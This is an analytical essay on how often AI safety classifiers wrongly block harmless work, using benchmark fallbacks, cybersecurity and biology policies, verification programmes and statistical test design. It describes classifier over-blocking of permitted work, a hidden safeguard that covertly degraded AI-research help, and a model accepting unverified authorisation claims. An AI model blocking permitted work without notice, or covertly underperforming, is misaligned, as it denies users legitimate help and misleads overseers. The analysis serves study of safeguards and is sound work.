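When Fable 5 came out, companies that rank AI models could either let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions and credit Fable 5 with the result, or count every flagged question as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used Opus 4.8's answers and named the benchmarks this mainly affected, including the graduate-level GPQA. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published scores that counted refusals as failures. It did the same for the next model in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

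| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers counted | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The fall on GPQA Diamond, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th, means that the classifiers flagged at least 38% of the questions, because Opus 4.8 must have answered that many correctly in Fable 5's place. The overall index barely changed, since most of its tests have nothing to do with biology or hacking. The stronger model has the lower index score, probably because Vals AI has changed the tests in the index, so the two models' scores can't show a trend.

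On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved the fallback model. According to the published figures, Fable 5.1 solved about 42% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 16% of those involving the fallback that were solved. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that ranks models, recorded fallbacks for Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks in its own index, mostly science questions, and on 2% of tasks in its separate test of office-style work. For Fable 5.1, it reported that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. That figure can't be compared directly with the 8% for Fable 5, because it measures tokens rather than tasks, and a flagged task might use many tokens or few.

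Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks from professional work, ran the cleanest test of a change in classifiers. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable 5's scores before and after Anthropic added the stricter cybersecurity classifier of 30 June. On a software engineering benchmark, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software fell by only two points, and those on a benchmark of professional services work barely changed.

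Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier. This is an inference, since Mercor gives no count of blocked tasks, but it is a good one because Anthropic had said the new classifier would flag more harmless debugging. If Mercor is right, harmless users lost a good part of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 (which scored 45.3%), even though Fable 5 itself had not changed.

### Logic puzzles

In all of these tests, some blocks follow from a policy that covers biology or hacking. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) inadvertently tested models on topics that no such policy should cover. Eisner gave 25 models 600 of the benchmark's logic puzzles, which are hidden in invented records such as shipping invoices and hotel logbooks.

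| Model | Puzzles blocked by the provider's filter |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 585 |
| Fable 5 | 206 |
| Opus 5 | 176 |
| Sonnet 5 | 155 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 on this test and was the worst affected of these Claude models, although Anthropic had announced fewer false positives for it. Opus 5.5, the newest of them, came out three weeks later, also in September, and was among the least affected. It has classifiers for more subjects than Opus 5 and answered 591 of the 600 questions.

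Eisner's puzzles are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are interrupted, because one program generated them all and a single feature of their format could set off a classifier hundreds of times. Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 puzzles presented in formal notation but only 56 of the other 480. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which classifier responded, but it may have been the distillation classifier, since a large batch of similar machine-written questions could look like an attempt to copy the model. The blocks are still clearly errors, and a new release made them almost three times as common.

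### Opus 5 and Fable 5 side by side

Anthropic published a more useful comparison in the July system card for Opus 5. It ran several models on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs. When a classifier flagged a Claude model, Opus 4.8 took over.

| Model | Score | Attempts with a flag | Calls to the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
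| Opus 5 | 44.4% | 4% | 5% |
| Fable 5 | 33.7% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

The share of attempts is probably the fairer measure, because one flag can send the rest of a conversation to the fallback model, which inflates the share of calls. It still differs more than sixfold between the two Claude models. The sample is small, though. If the same tasks caused the flags each time, 26% of attempts is about 19 tasks and 4% is about three. Some of those tasks involved biology, where Fable 5 still had its broad launch policy and Opus 5 had no comparable block.

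OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a classifier, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's classifiers are more accurate. FrontierBench contains no harmful requests, and a model with no classifier would get the same result.

The system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also compare how the models' safeguards treat cybersecurity work. The table shows those results beside a measure of danger, the number of full exploits each model produced in 410 runs of the ExploitBench test with safeguards off. The exploit figures for the Fable models come from the Mythos versions.

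| Model | Date in 2026 | Full exploits | Defensive coding blocked | Harmful cyber requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 132 | The most | Nearly all |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 0 | Less than Fable 5.1 | Far fewer than Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 99 | Less than Fable 5.1 | Almost as many as Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 222 | Much less than Fable 5 | All those in the test |

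Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both block far fewer requests to search source code for vulnerabilities than Fable 5 does. Anthropic considers the small difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to be within the noise. The reduced blocking follows from the change in policy, so the results on defensive coding are more informative.

### Why Opus 5 triggers fewer flags

The two models are close in general ability, so that can't explain the gap. Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software problems, and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, they scored 56.3% and 56.5% without tools. Artificial Analysis put Opus 5 more than 100 rating points ahead of Fable 5 on its test of office-style work. Few of Fable 5's tasks on that test had fallen back in June.

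The FrontierBench scores exaggerate Opus 5's lead over Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 did part of Fable 5's work. If Fable 5's flagged attempts succeeded only as often as Opus 4.8 does on average, Fable 5 scored about 39% on its other attempts, which is still no higher than Opus 5's score.

The amount of defensive work each model blocked fits how dangerous the model is better than when it was released. Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5, so Anthropic had time to learn from its mistakes, but Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 and also blocked little defensive work. Fable 5.1, which had a wider safety margin, came out after Opus 5 and blocked more.

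How dangerous a model is doesn't fully explain how much harmless work its classifiers block. Fable 5.1 is better than Fable 5 at writing exploits, but its classifiers block less defensive coding. Whatever improved between June and September, whether the policy, the training data or the classifier's accuracy, may have helped Opus 5 too. Opus 5's classifiers caught almost as many harmful requests as Fable 5's, and Anthropic's automated attacker rarely got past either. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had made its classifiers quite a bit better but could not give them to Fable 5 because of the company's dispute with the White House. He offers no direct evidence, but this would explain why Fable 5 users had to wait for better classifiers.

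However, catching "almost as many" could allow far fewer false positives without any gain in accuracy. In the bell-curve model with a d' of 5, lowering the catch rate from 99.9% to 99% cuts the false-positive rate from about 2.8% to 0.4%. This sevenfold drop is about the size of the gap on FrontierBench. Anthropic could have accepted a few more misses on Opus 5 because each miss would do less damage. Mowshowitz thinks such a trade would be well worth making.

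The guarded models may also account for some of the difference. Anthropic's first-stage cyber classifier is a probe, so it can make different mistakes on different models. The classifiers also judge what the model writes. Two models given the same harmless task may run different commands, and one model's commands may look more like an attack.

The assessment of danger here is Anthropic's own, and others dispute it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. In biology, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still considered Mythos 5 more dangerous, partly because Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required.

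Mowshowitz is not persuaded, arguing that a competent user could correct those faults with better instructions. He also asks why Fable 5 needs strict biology classifiers if Opus 5 does not. If he is right, either Opus 5 was blocking too little or Fable 5 was blocking too much, and harmless users of the two models were treated very differently because of a judgement that could easily have been made differently.

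## Why biology, cybersecurity and other domains differ

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of all sessions. But Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, counted refusals on about 35% of its tasks. These figures can all be accurate, because most people never ask about the subjects the classifiers guard. The overall average mainly describes those people, so it tells a virologist or a security engineer little. It would also fall if more people used the model to write emails, even if the classifiers triggered just as often on the virologist's questions.

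Domains differ in how much legitimate work resembles what the policy forbids, and false positives happen in that work. They also differ in how rare misuse is and how much harm a missed case does, which together determine how cautious the threshold should be. A better classifier can help less in domains where the purpose of a request is often unclear from the request itself. The table gives rough judgements because developers rarely publish misuse rates by domain.

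| Domain | Legitimate work near the boundary | Cost of a miss | Does the text reveal the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A great deal | Ranges from nothing to serious damage | Often not |
| Biology and chemistry | A great deal in research | Possibly catastrophic | Often not in research, usually in schoolwork |
| Copying a model's reasoning | Little | Rivals gain abilities, perhaps without safeguards | Usually |
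| Building frontier AI | Little overall, but central to a few people's jobs | Disputed | Purpose matters little to the policy |
| Child sexual abuse material | Little | Severe | Usually |

Cybersecurity and biology can justify equally strict thresholds for opposite reasons. Criminals can make money from hacking, so many are likely to try. Far fewer people want a biological weapon, but one successful attack could kill a great many. The threshold formula gives almost the same result when misuse is a hundred times rarer but does a hundred times more damage.

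### Four categories of cybersecurity request

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests by how much they could help an attacker.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
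| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, accepting some mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than they help defenders, but it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection and moving data out of a network. A company might do both to check whether its own alarms work. Fable 5's classifiers would block that company's requests, and those blocks would be correct under the policy.

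The policy therefore determines which errors a better classifier can remove. A better base model may stop the classifier from misclassifying ordinary debugging as an attack. But the policy requires the classifier to block a penetration tester's request, so that block doesn't count as a false positive. The false-positive rate for cybersecurity could fall to zero while every penetration tester remained blocked.

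Some of the category boundaries require a good understanding of code, so better base models should help classifiers apply them. For example, a classifier has to distinguish debugging malware, which is prohibited, from debugging an ordinary program. Taking malware apart is benign, but an analyst may first have to get a broken sample running, which looks much like debugging it.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

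Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to check whether the login page of a named company can be bypassed, and they all use exactly the same words. The company hired 990 of them to test its security, and the other ten want to break in. (Nobody hires 990 testers for one login page, but the same proportions could hold across many companies.)

A classifier that reads only the text must give all 1,000 requests the same score, so it can block everyone or nobody. If it flagged 30% at random, it would stop 30% of the intruders and 30% of the testers, so d' for this group is zero. A better base model might estimate more accurately that 1% of the senders are intruders, which would help the developer choose a policy, but no model could identify which ten they are from identical text.

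With these proportions, blocking everyone is worthwhile if a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a new guarded model is so good at hacking that this ratio exceeds 99, the developer has reason to start blocking all 990 testers at once, however good its classifier is.

Real requests usually come with more context, but an attacker can invent it. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and a user can claim permission they don't have. More capable models aren't necessarily more sceptical of such claims. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

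Developers can also rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as access to source code. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. People defending their own software normally have the source code, and attackers often don't, so this rule lets many defenders through without a judgment about their intentions. It also blocks a hospital that wants to check a program it bought from a supplier, because the hospital has only the compiled version. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for examining compiled programs.

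Cybersecurity defenders can lose a lot when a classifier blocks them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Mozilla used its special access to Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which it later fixed in one version of Firefox. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, dozens of security experts and executives argued in an open letter that the restriction could slow the people who fix flaws before hackers exploit them. They were objecting to a government order, but defenders lose the same help when a classifier blocks their requests.

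### Vaccines, drugs and weapons

In cybersecurity, the system owner's permission usually determines whether a test is legitimate. In biology, there is often no comparable fact at the time of the request, because the same work can lead to a treatment or a weapon depending on what someone does next.

Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. It also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A question about how that toxin works could come from a pharmacologist or from someone planning a poisoning, and the pharmacologist's intentions could later change.

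The most dangerous requests may also look the most professional. In Anthropic's tests of chemical risks, Mythos 5 helped non-experts but gave more capable help to users with more expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons, although it was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most leading specialists. A classifier that looks for clumsy or openly malicious questions would miss such teams. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programmes.

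The harm from blocking this research is growing. Anthropic reported that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 targets in one study yielded strong candidates. Biologists outside the access programme could not use the same ability through Fable 5.

Better classifiers can still help with everyday biology. A question about a blood test or a school lesson on cells is usually easy to recognize as harmless, and the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% mainly helped with such questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. In August Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

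A month later, Anthropic listed biology among the areas where its false-positive rates were lowest. The two statements can both be true. The policy covers dual-use research, so blocking a virologist who does such research counts as a correct flag rather than a false positive.

### Domains with clearer boundaries

Requests to copy a model's reasoning, one form of distillation, are usually easier to judge. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's classifiers block prompts that ask Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word or write all of it to an outside file. Users can still ask why Claude did something or have it walk through a code review. Few people need the exact reasoning, and the policy forbids the request itself, so the user's purpose doesn't matter.

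Distillation is harder to detect when it consists of many ordinary questions, which can look like a benchmark such as Eisner's logic puzzles.

Child sexual abuse material has an even clearer boundary. A request to produce it is unacceptable whatever the reason, so a classifier doesn't have to separate good purposes from bad ones. Most of the difficult cases are questions that parents, teachers, survivors and content moderators ask about abuse. Sonnet 5 was too cautious with some of these, including questions about moderation. The wording normally shows that the asker wants to prevent or understand harm, so better language understanding should reduce these errors. This is a prediction based on the nature of the domain, though, and Sonnet 5's refusals don't measure any classifier's false-positive rate.

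### Access programmes

When the wording of a request doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker, a developer can find out who the user is. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give verified users looser safeguards. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, published a researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. The researcher got approval because Anthropic now knew who they were, not by bypassing any safeguards.

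Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity has had three levels since 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
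| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking Red Team Access must attest to background checks and several security controls. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, among other evidence. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities remain forbidden at every access level.

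Defense Access covers some work that Anthropic had classed as benign in July, including incident response and the study of malware. Anthropic never meant Fable 5's classifiers to block this work, so some security staff are in effect proving their identity to avoid the classifiers' mistakes. Anthropic says even approved users may be blocked from doing permitted work.

For biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research. OpenAI's equivalent, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is also for organisations and requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its terms also call for a named person to monitor insider threats, and for a report within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. These conditions make sense because verifying a laboratory doesn't verify everyone who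 works there. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI describes a separate route for selected institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted cybersecurity defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so they could hunt for bugs and study malware.

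Neither company appears to publish how many users it has approved across these programmes. Most of the available figures are for Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Axios reported that more than 200 companies and governments had access in June. Calculating what share of legitimate users the programmes reach would also require knowing how many apply and how many need access but never apply.

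In the login page example, suppose the developer verifies 900 of the 990 testers and stops blocking them. The number of harmless users blocked falls from 990 to 90, a drop of about 91%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A drop like this helps the people involved, but it isn't evidence that better base models produce better classifiers.

Verification also strengthens the case for blocking everyone else. Intruders made up 1% of the original group, but they make up 10% of the 100 people who remain unverified. Blocking that group is now worthwhile if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm, down from 99 times before verification. A successful access programme can therefore give a developer less reason to loosen its classifier for the general public. Those still blocked would include freelancers, new firms and anyone who can't or won't hand over identity documents.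 Under Anthropic's current rules, an independent penetration tester can't apply as an individual for the level that covers penetration testing.

Some of the sharpest objections from excluded researchers have come from AI research. Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 lists no verification route for this field comparable to those for cybersecurity and biology. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objects that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others, which he thinks increases the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argues that the restrictions would also obstruct people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

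Verification might not satisfy these critics even if Anthropic offered it. Anthropic says it is worried about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. It could therefore not want to speed up even a rival developer with good intentions and a confirmed identity.

### New abilities bring new guarded domains

Fable 5 added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry beyond weapons, for distillation and for frontier AI development. The frontier AI development classifier covers work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models.

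Anthropic said it added the AI development safeguard because its models had become able to speed up their own development. It dropped the original, hidden version within about a day of launch, after researchers protested. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that he could not trust the model in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier that openly downgraded AI development requests, as it did in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic soon adopted that design.

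Replacing the hidden safeguard with a visible one may increase false positives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that it had expected very few false positives from the hidden version, which it could target more narrowly, whereas a visible safeguard has to withstand probing. The company gave no figure for the expected increase.

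### Falling rates and a rising total

The overall false positive rate can rise even if every existing classifier improves, because developers may add classifiers for new domains. Suppose a developer's first classifier blocks 0.20% of all harmless requests. With each new generation of models, the developer halves the rate of every existing classifier and adds one for a new domain, which also starts at 0.20%. If no request triggers two classifiers, the overall rate rises from 0.20% to 0.30% in the second generation and 0.35% in the third.

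| Model generation | Existing domains | New domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.35% |
| 4 | 0.175% | 0.20% | 0.375% |

The total keeps rising towards 0.40%. If each new domain starts at rate f and keeps a share r of its false positives from one generation to the next, the total approaches f / (1 − r). Even if every existing rate fell by 85% per generation, which would be very fast, r would be 0.15 and the limit would be about 0.24%. The total would still be slightly higher than at the start, because the newest domain alone contributes 0.20%.

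For total false positives to fall, newly guarded domains must be smaller or be added less often. Anthropic's recent additions give mixed evidence of this. The AI development safeguard initially affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, a small share compared with the cybersecurity and biology classifiers on Fable 5. But cybersecurity and biology are large subjects, and Anthropic guarded both much more heavily in the same release.

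Covering more domains can also require more compute. Four separate systems like Anthropic's newest published design would each add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, or about 4% in total. Sharing the probes or the second-stage classifier would reduce this, so compute is probably the easier part of the problem.

Users can also lose more from each false positive as models improve. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, while the model that would otherwise have answered them keeps improving. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. A defender whose harmless request goes to the fallback model in November therefore loses more than one who was blocked in September, unless Anthropic also upgrades the fallback model.

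For many other users, the loss is small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A researcher whose work resembles that test would barely notice the safeguards, while a penetration tester using the same model could lose most of its advantage over Opus 4.8.

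## What data would test the expectation

A developer that has kept its old base models could test the accuracy version of the expectation now. It would build a classifier from an old model and another from a new model in the same way, set both to catch the same share of harmful requests, and count the harmless requests each one flags. Sharma and colleagues came close to this in 2025 with five sizes of Claude model, but their classifiers stopped only 20% of attacks, far fewer than a deployed system has to stop. No developer appears to have published this comparison across model generations at a realistic catch rate.

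### Changing one thing at a time

Testers have to keep three things fixed: a sample of harmless requests for each domain, a written policy, and a held-out set of harmful requests for setting every classifier to the same catch rate, say 99%. Experts in each domain would label the samples. The cybersecurity sample, for example, should contain plenty of debugging, log analysis and incident response, because false positives are common there. Requests that are legitimate but prohibited, such as a penetration tester's, need a separate label so that testers can report how the policy affects these users separately from the classifier's mistakes.

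New releases usually change the guarded model and the classifier together. To separate the two effects, testers need to test the old and new models with both the old and new classifiers. The false-positive rates below are invented.

| | Old guarded model | New guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier from old base model | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Classifier from new base model | 0.06% | 0.08% |

Comparing only the released systems would show the false positive rate falling from 0.10% to 0.08%. The full grid shows that the new base model cut false positives by about 40%, while the new guarded model raised them by a third or more, perhaps because it writes longer technical answers. Further runs would change the design, the training data and the policy, one at a time. Both classifiers should also cost the same to run, or the newer one may do better only because the developer spent more on it.

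Probes need a different procedure because they read the guarded model's activations. After each model update, testers should test the probe unchanged, then with its threshold reset, then after retraining. In one of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, an update at least halved the false-positive rate of an unchanged probe, which a developer could mistake for progress. They also found that a check based on AUROC detected only about 2% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check that estimated the rate directly from stored harmless prompts detected about 92%.

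Testers also have to count errors at the threshold the system uses. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated some published results for guardrails that compare texts by similarity. The original code estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds, which gave one classifier a false-positive rate of 50%. A direct count found 23 false positives in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

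A fixed sample goes out of date as people find new uses for AI, so testers should add fresh traffic every year and run the old classifiers on it too. Suppose an old classifier flags 0.10% of harmless requests from 2026 and 0.20% of those from 2028, while a new one flags 0.05% and 0.10%. If the new classifier replaced the old one between those years, users would see a rate of 0.10% in both. The new classifier makes half as many errors on each sample, but the requests have become harder to judge. Testers can also use fresh requests to detect whether a developer has trained on the fixed sample, even by accident.

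### How many requests it takes

For two classifiers with false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of harmless requests each must judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Difference to detect | Harmless requests per classifier |
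|---|---|
| 5% or 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% or 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.10% or 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.05% or 0.04% | 706,000 |

Detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.05% would take nearly 400 times as many questions as the 120 in the outside test of Fable 5. In a specialist domain where classifiers flag several percent of harmless work, detecting a halving would take only about a thousand requests, which outside researchers could afford.

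The formula assumes that each classifier judges a different sample. When both judge the same requests, only those they disagree on help show which has the lower false positive rate. If the better classifier's false positives are all among those of the worse one, about 16,000 requests are enough to tell 0.10% from 0.05%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the test still needs about 47,000.

A developer may only want to show that its classifier's false positive rate is below some limit. If the classifier flags none of 6,000 harmless requests, its true rate is below 0.05% with 95% confidence, because a classifier with a rate of exactly 0.05% would have only a 5% chance of flagging none. This test needs relatively few requests, but a classifier with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, would still fail it about 45% of the time by flagging at least one request.

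Testers need more requests when sessions are long, because flags cluster within sessions. If the 47,000 requests came from sessions of 100 exchanges, with a modest correlation of 0.05 between exchanges in the same session, testers would need about 280,000 requests to get the same precision. They should still sample whole sessions, so they can also count how many are interrupted.

The harmful set matters just as much and is easier to neglect. If a classifier catches 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, its true catch rate could be from about 98.2% to 99.5%. In the bell-curve model with a d' of 5, those catch rates correspond to false-positive rates of 0.18% to 0.80%. So two equally accurate classifiers with the same measured catch rate could differ fourfold in false positives. With 10,000 harmful requests, the false-positive range narrows to 0.30%–0.47%. Using the same harmful set for every classifier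 removes some, but not all, of this uncertainty.

### Labels when flags are rare

To measure a classifier's false-positive rate on 47,000 supposedly harmless requests, experts only need to check the requests it flags. Reading all 47,000 would take about 1,600 hours at two minutes each. Suppose 30 of the requests are really harmful, and the classifier flags all 30 along with 47 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate would appear to be 0.16% when it is really 0.10%. Checking the 77 flagged requests corrects the error. Any harmful request that the classifier missed barely affects the result, because it only makes the count of harmless requests slightly too high.

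Very low false-positive rates are hard to interpret unless someone has fully checked the test data for unsafe content. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail that scores answers as a model writes them. It gives average false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for answers from two models, but calls these rates "apparent" because nobody had fully checked the five test datasets.

Reviewers may be inclined to agree with a classifier if they know it flagged a request, so testers should mix in unflagged requests without saying which are which. Experts will also disagree about some dual-use requests. If they disagree about 10 of 47 apparent false positives, testers should report the false positive rate as a range, from 0.08% to 0.10%.

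Live traffic is harder to measure because privacy rules or staff time may limit how many flags reviewers can read. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier flagged about 595. If reviewers check 20 of those and judge 17 to be false, the true share of false flags could be between about 62% and 97%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.04% to 0.06%. A sample this small could miss a real fall of a quarter in that rate.

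Harmful requests that the classifier misses are very hard to find in live traffic. In that example only five got through, so reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged requests at random would have about a 5% chance of finding even one. The catch rate therefore has to be measured on a set of harmful requests built for testing, and part of that set needs replacing each year as attackers change their methods.

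### Patterns for and against

The same data can support one version of the expectation and count against another.

| Version | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Classifiers from newer base models flag fewer harmless requests when policy, design, training data and catch rate stay the same | The rate stays flat when only the base model changes, and falls only when the developer narrows the policy or accepts more misses |
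| Traffic | Each new flagship model blocks a smaller share of fresh harmless requests at launch than the one before | Rates fall in the months after each launch but jump back with the next model, or new guarded domains cancel the gains |
| Total cost | Computing cost, delay and lost work all shrink relative to the value of the guarded model | Computing gets cheaper, but blocked users lose more because the fallback model lags further behind |

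For the total-cost row, testers would also run each wrongly flagged request through the guarded model with its classifiers off and compare the answer with what the user received.

A mixed result is quite likely. The accuracy version of the expectation might hold for schoolwork and debugging but fail for permitted virology, where the user's purpose may not be clear from the text.

A single fall in the false positive rate from one generation to the next is weak evidence of a trend. If the rate were as likely to rise as to fall with each new generation, five falls in a row, which take six generations to observe, would happen about 3% of the time. Testers should write down in advance which patterns would count for and against each version of the expectation, since almost any series contains a stretch that looks like progress.

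### How Meta halved its mistakes

Social media companies have run automated filters for much longer than AI developers have run safety classifiers, and Meta's record shows how a policy change can look like a gain in accuracy. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would focus its proactive enforcement on illegal and severe content and rely more on user reports for lesser violations. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since the previous quarter. Before the change, it had estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be wrong.

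Meta used extra signals to make some classifiers more accurate. But it also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds for others, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. If a platform removes half as much content and the same share of removals is wrong, its mistakes halve without any gain in accuracy. For this reason, the digital-rights group SMEX objected that Meta was partly just looking for fewer violations.

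Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. This drop doesn't directly explain why mistakes halved, because Meta's earlier estimate of its mistakes excluded actions against large spam attacks.

The best evidence of a real improvement is prevalence, the share of viewed content that breaks the rules. It stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, so many of the abandoned removals had probably done little good. But the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%, and Meta attributed part of that rise to its work on reducing mistakes. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in mistakes came from accuracy and how much from leniency, which is also true of Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks.

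Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) raised the claimed reduction to more than 75%. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported global precision for the first time, at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore wrong, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts was wrongly removed. A company can accurately report whichever of these error rates suits it.

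Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists overall precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. Facebook's figure had hardly changed since 2025. In the first half of 2026, Meta also used large language models to find nudity its systems had missed, and the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. For nudity, Meta seems to have used better models mainly to catch more violations.

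Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. In the same quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. A test of safety classifiers should therefore have new reviewers relabel part of the old sample every year, and should run long enough that a temporary problem does not decide the result.

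### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

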